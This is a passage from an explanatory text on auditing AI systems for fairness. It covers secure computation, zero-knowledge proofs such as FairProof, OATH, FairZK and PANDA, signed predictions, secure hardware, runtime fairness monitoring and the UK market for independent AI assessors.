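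Secure computation replaces that third party with a procedure. Three colleagues can use a simple version to find their average salary. The first adds a secret random number to their own salary and whispers the total to the second. The second adds their own salary and whispers the new total to the third. The third does the same and whispers the result to the first, who subtracts the random number and divides by three. Nobody has revealed their salary, though the first and third could work out the second's by comparing the total the first sent with the total the third received.

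*Blind Justice* (2018) used this kind of technique to let a regulator certify a model's fairness when neither the regulator nor the company could read people's sensitive data. Segal, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data*, developed a version that works for any trained classifier:

1. The regulator collects test cases, each with a group and a correct answer, and keeps them secret so that the company can't train its model on them.
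2. The company enters its model and the regulator enters its cases. Their computers jointly run the model on every case without either side seeing the other's input.
3. The regulator learns only whether the gap between groups passes the test, and a hash of the model. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes it.
4. If the model passes, the regulator signs the hash together with the fairness definition and the limit.
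5. When a client later uses the model, the client and the company run another joint computation. It gives the client an answer and the hash of the model that produced it, and the client checks the regulator's signature.

The test allows for chance. If the measured gap is g and the limit is ε, the number of cases from each group must be at least

2 ÷ (ε − g)² × ln(2 × groups × outcomes ÷ δ)

where δ is the accepted risk of error. For two groups, two outcomes, a measured gap of five points, a limit of ten and a 5% risk, that is about 4,060 people per group. The equivalence test in the section on bias audits needed only about 520 for the same five-point margin. Segal and colleagues' rule is more cautious because it holds for any selection rate, without the usual approximations.

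Segal and colleagues estimate that checking the hash adds about 25% to the computing resources needed for each answer. This is on top of secure computation, which already needs far more than running the model normally. They accept that their method makes sense only where a service would use secure computation anyway. An employer with thousands of applicants probably wouldn't use it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

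A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince others that a statement about its secret model is true without revealing anything else about the model. The company first publishes a commitment, which hides the model but prevents the company from swapping it for another. It then runs a fairness calculation privately and produces a proof that the calculation is correct for the committed model. Anyone can check the proof, and a false claim has almost no chance of passing.

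*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) applied this to individual fairness by giving each customer a certificate for their own case. For every possible value of the protected characteristics, the program works out how far the customer's other details could move before the decision changed. The certificate contains the smallest of these distances. To keep the proof short, the program uses a cautious estimate, so the true distance may be larger. On the German credit data, a certificate took about 1.17 minutes to produce and took up 43.5 kilobytes.

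FairProof only works on tiny networks because it explores the regions into which a network divides its inputs, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Later systems avoid this problem, mostly by proving something different.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | One person's decision doesn't depend on protected characteristics, even after small changes to other details | About 130 parameters | 1 to 4 minutes per person |
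| OATH | The gap between groups is within a limit on real queries | 42.5 million parameters | 0.23 seconds for the client, plus 9.7 seconds per query later |
| FairZK | An upper limit on the gap, given statistics about the population | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| PANDA | Small changes to one input don't change the answer | 2.9 million parameters | Up to about 5.6 minutes per input |

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes a system that covers both the audit and the model's later use. The company commits to its model and proves that the model's fairness gap is within a set limit on the company's own dataset. Clients then use the service almost as usual, except that each client signs their query, the company signs the answer, and the client sends a hash of both to the auditor. Later the company proves that the gap was also within the limit on the real queries,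 and that the committed model produced the answers to a random sample of them.

Checking a random sample of queries takes much less work than checking them all. If the company had used another model for 1% of queries, checking 300 at random would detect it 95% of the time, by the same calculation as the zero-failure bound. The 9.7 seconds in the table is an average over all queries, including those that nobody checks in full.

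Franzese and colleagues assume that the company, the auditor and the clients don't collude, and that clients describe themselves truthfully. They argue that legal penalties deter regulators from colluding with companies. The assumption that there is no collusion is harder to justify for a commercial auditor who hopes the company will hire them again.

The proof in *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's weights and two public facts about the population, without running the model on individual cases. The two facts are how far apart the two groups' averages are on each input, and how far any individual can be from their group's average. If both distances are small and the weights don't magnify them much, the groups' average scores must be close. But a small gap in scores can become a large gap in decisions. If everyone in group A scores 0.51 and everyone in group B scores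 0.49, the scores differ by only 0.02, but a threshold of 0.50 selects all of group A and none of group B.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, which proves local robustness. It took 226 seconds to prove a result for a network that an ordinary verifier, with full access to the model, checked in 0.44 seconds. Secrecy made the work about 500 times slower. The full slowdown is somewhat greater, because the test version left out the steps that hide the model. PANDA also reveals the network's layout, proves its result for a version of the network with rounded numbers, and can't prove some true claims.

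Language models remain the hardest case. Zhang and colleagues cite a system, zkLLM, that needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. The name-swap test described earlier used 368 pairs of CVs and so produced 736 answers. At 15 minutes each, proving that the committed model gave all of them would take more than a week.

### Signatures and secure hardware

Signed predictions are a less demanding way to hold a provider to account. Lopez-Paz and colleagues propose that the provider publish a key for each snapshot of its model and sign each prediction with the matching secret key. A rejected applicant could then show which snapshot the provider had named as the source of the decision, even after an update. They acknowledge that the signature doesn't prove that the named snapshot made the prediction. The signature makes it harder for the provider to deny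 its claim later, but someone still has to check whether the claim is true.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses secure hardware for that check. The owner loads the model and the auditor loads the test into a sealed area of a processor, which neither can inspect. The hardware runs the test and publishes the result with hashes of the model and the test code. Users can later ask for similar evidence that their answer comes from the audited model. This method avoids most of the computation that a zero-knowledge proof needs, but everyone must trust the maker of the chip.

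### What cryptography cannot supply

A cryptographic proof can show that a company did a calculation correctly, but not that it was the right calculation. Segal and colleagues start from an accepted definition of fairness. OATH can reach equal selection rates by setting a different pass mark for each group. American law has banned different cutoffs by race or sex in employment tests since 1991, so a hiring tool that did this could have a valid proof and still be illegal.

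The proofs also depend on the owner supplying complete data. *ZK-SR117* (2026) reports proofs about the gap in approval rates on 32,768 real American mortgage applications. The proven gap was within 0.3 percentage points of the true one, and each of the 32 batches took under four seconds. The rows are picked at random after the bank has committed to its data, so the bank can't choose convenient ones. But if the bank had left awkward applications out of the file before committing to it, the result would be wrong even though every proof was correct.

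OATH reduces this problem by testing real queries, which should later reveal whether the dataset used at the first stage was unrepresentative. It can't cover people who never applied, perhaps because they expected to be rejected. FairZK relies on public statistics, but a census describes a country's residents, who may differ a great deal from the people who apply for a particular job.

### Why a result expires

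An audit covers one version of a system and one population. If the vendor retrains the model, its hash changes and the regulator's signature no longer matches. The applicants can also change while the model stays the same, which is the distribution shift described earlier.

The system's own decisions can also change the population. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a college that announces the exam grade it requires. Some students pay for private lessons to reach it. If the college raises the grade to keep out weaker students, well-qualified students may also have to spend more, a cost that an audit of last year's grades could not have measured.

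### Watching a system in use

Henzinger and colleagues designed software that monitors fairness as decisions happen, without needing access to the model. It reads a stream of events, such as "applicant from group A, credit score 3, loan granted", and keeps running counts. After each event, it takes less than a millisecond to update its estimate of the gap between groups and the interval around that estimate.

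The interval narrows as more decisions are observed. Suppose the true selection rates are 38% and 24%, and the observed rates match them. By the ordinary formula, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 27 points after 100 decisions per group, from 10 to 18 after 1,000, and from 12.7 to 15.3 after 10,000.

However, an ordinary 95% interval is reliable only at one moment chosen in advance. Someone who checks after every decision will eventually see an interval that misses the true gap, and may accuse a fair system. Henzinger and colleagues call the ordinary guarantee "pointwise" and also offer a "uniform" one, under which there is a 95% probability that all the intervals, past and future, contain the true value. The uniform guarantee requires wider intervals. With 52 weekly checks, for example, the Bonferroni correction would make every interval about two-thirds wider. Henzinger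 and colleagues use a more efficient method that works for any number of checks.

The monitor is designed for events that follow a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next event depends only on the current state and stays fixed over time. If the monitor receives all the relevant data, the method needs few other assumptions. If it receives applicants' groups and the bank's decisions but not the credit scores, the method also requires that the process has settled into a steady pattern, and someone has to supply an upper limit on how long the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state.

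Assuming that chances stay fixed is a strong assumption for a tool meant to catch changes. Suppose a system treats two groups alike for 10,000 decisions per group, and an update then creates a 14-point gap. After another 1,000 decisions per group, the average gap over the whole period is 1.3 points, so a monitor with a five-point limit would not raise an alert. The operator could restart the count after each known update and keep a separate count of recent decisions. Henzinger and colleagues have published another method for populations that change in response to decisions, but it offers only the pointwise guarantee.

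Monitoring also can't supply missing outcomes, such as whether the applicants a bank turned down would have repaid.

### The market for independent assessors

Most employers would have to hire someone to do this work. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market. They contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and employed an estimated 12,500 people. Independent assessors are a relatively small part of this market.

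The roadmap lists four barriers:

- **Quality.** Buyers can't easily tell good assessors from bad ones. Certificates of competence exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issues any. The technical standards are unfinished. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.
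- **Skills.** Assessors need some mixture of machine learning, law and knowledge of standards. Firms struggle to find people who have it, and nobody has settled what the mixture should be.
- **Access to information.** Companies hold back data and models to protect commercial secrets, or because they don't know what an assessor needs and fear revealing too much.
- **Innovation.** Testing methods have to keep up with new abilities, but assessors and developers have few places to work on them together.

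The government considered accrediting firms and certifying their methods, but decided the market was too immature for either. Certifying a method now could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. It chose to start with the people who carry out assessments, through a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics, define the necessary skills and list the information each type of assessment requires. An £11 million fund for new methods was due to open in spring 2026.

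Starting with skills is reasonable while the standards are unfinished, but it does little to give assessors access. The list of information is meant to lead to best-practice guidelines, and the government promised only to explore ways of putting them into effect later. If a client refuses to hand over data, the assessor can therefore decline the job or report the gap, but the roadmap gives them no power to demand the data. The roadmap also excludes the certification of AI products, so the screening tool would get no official mark even if a registered professional had assessed it.
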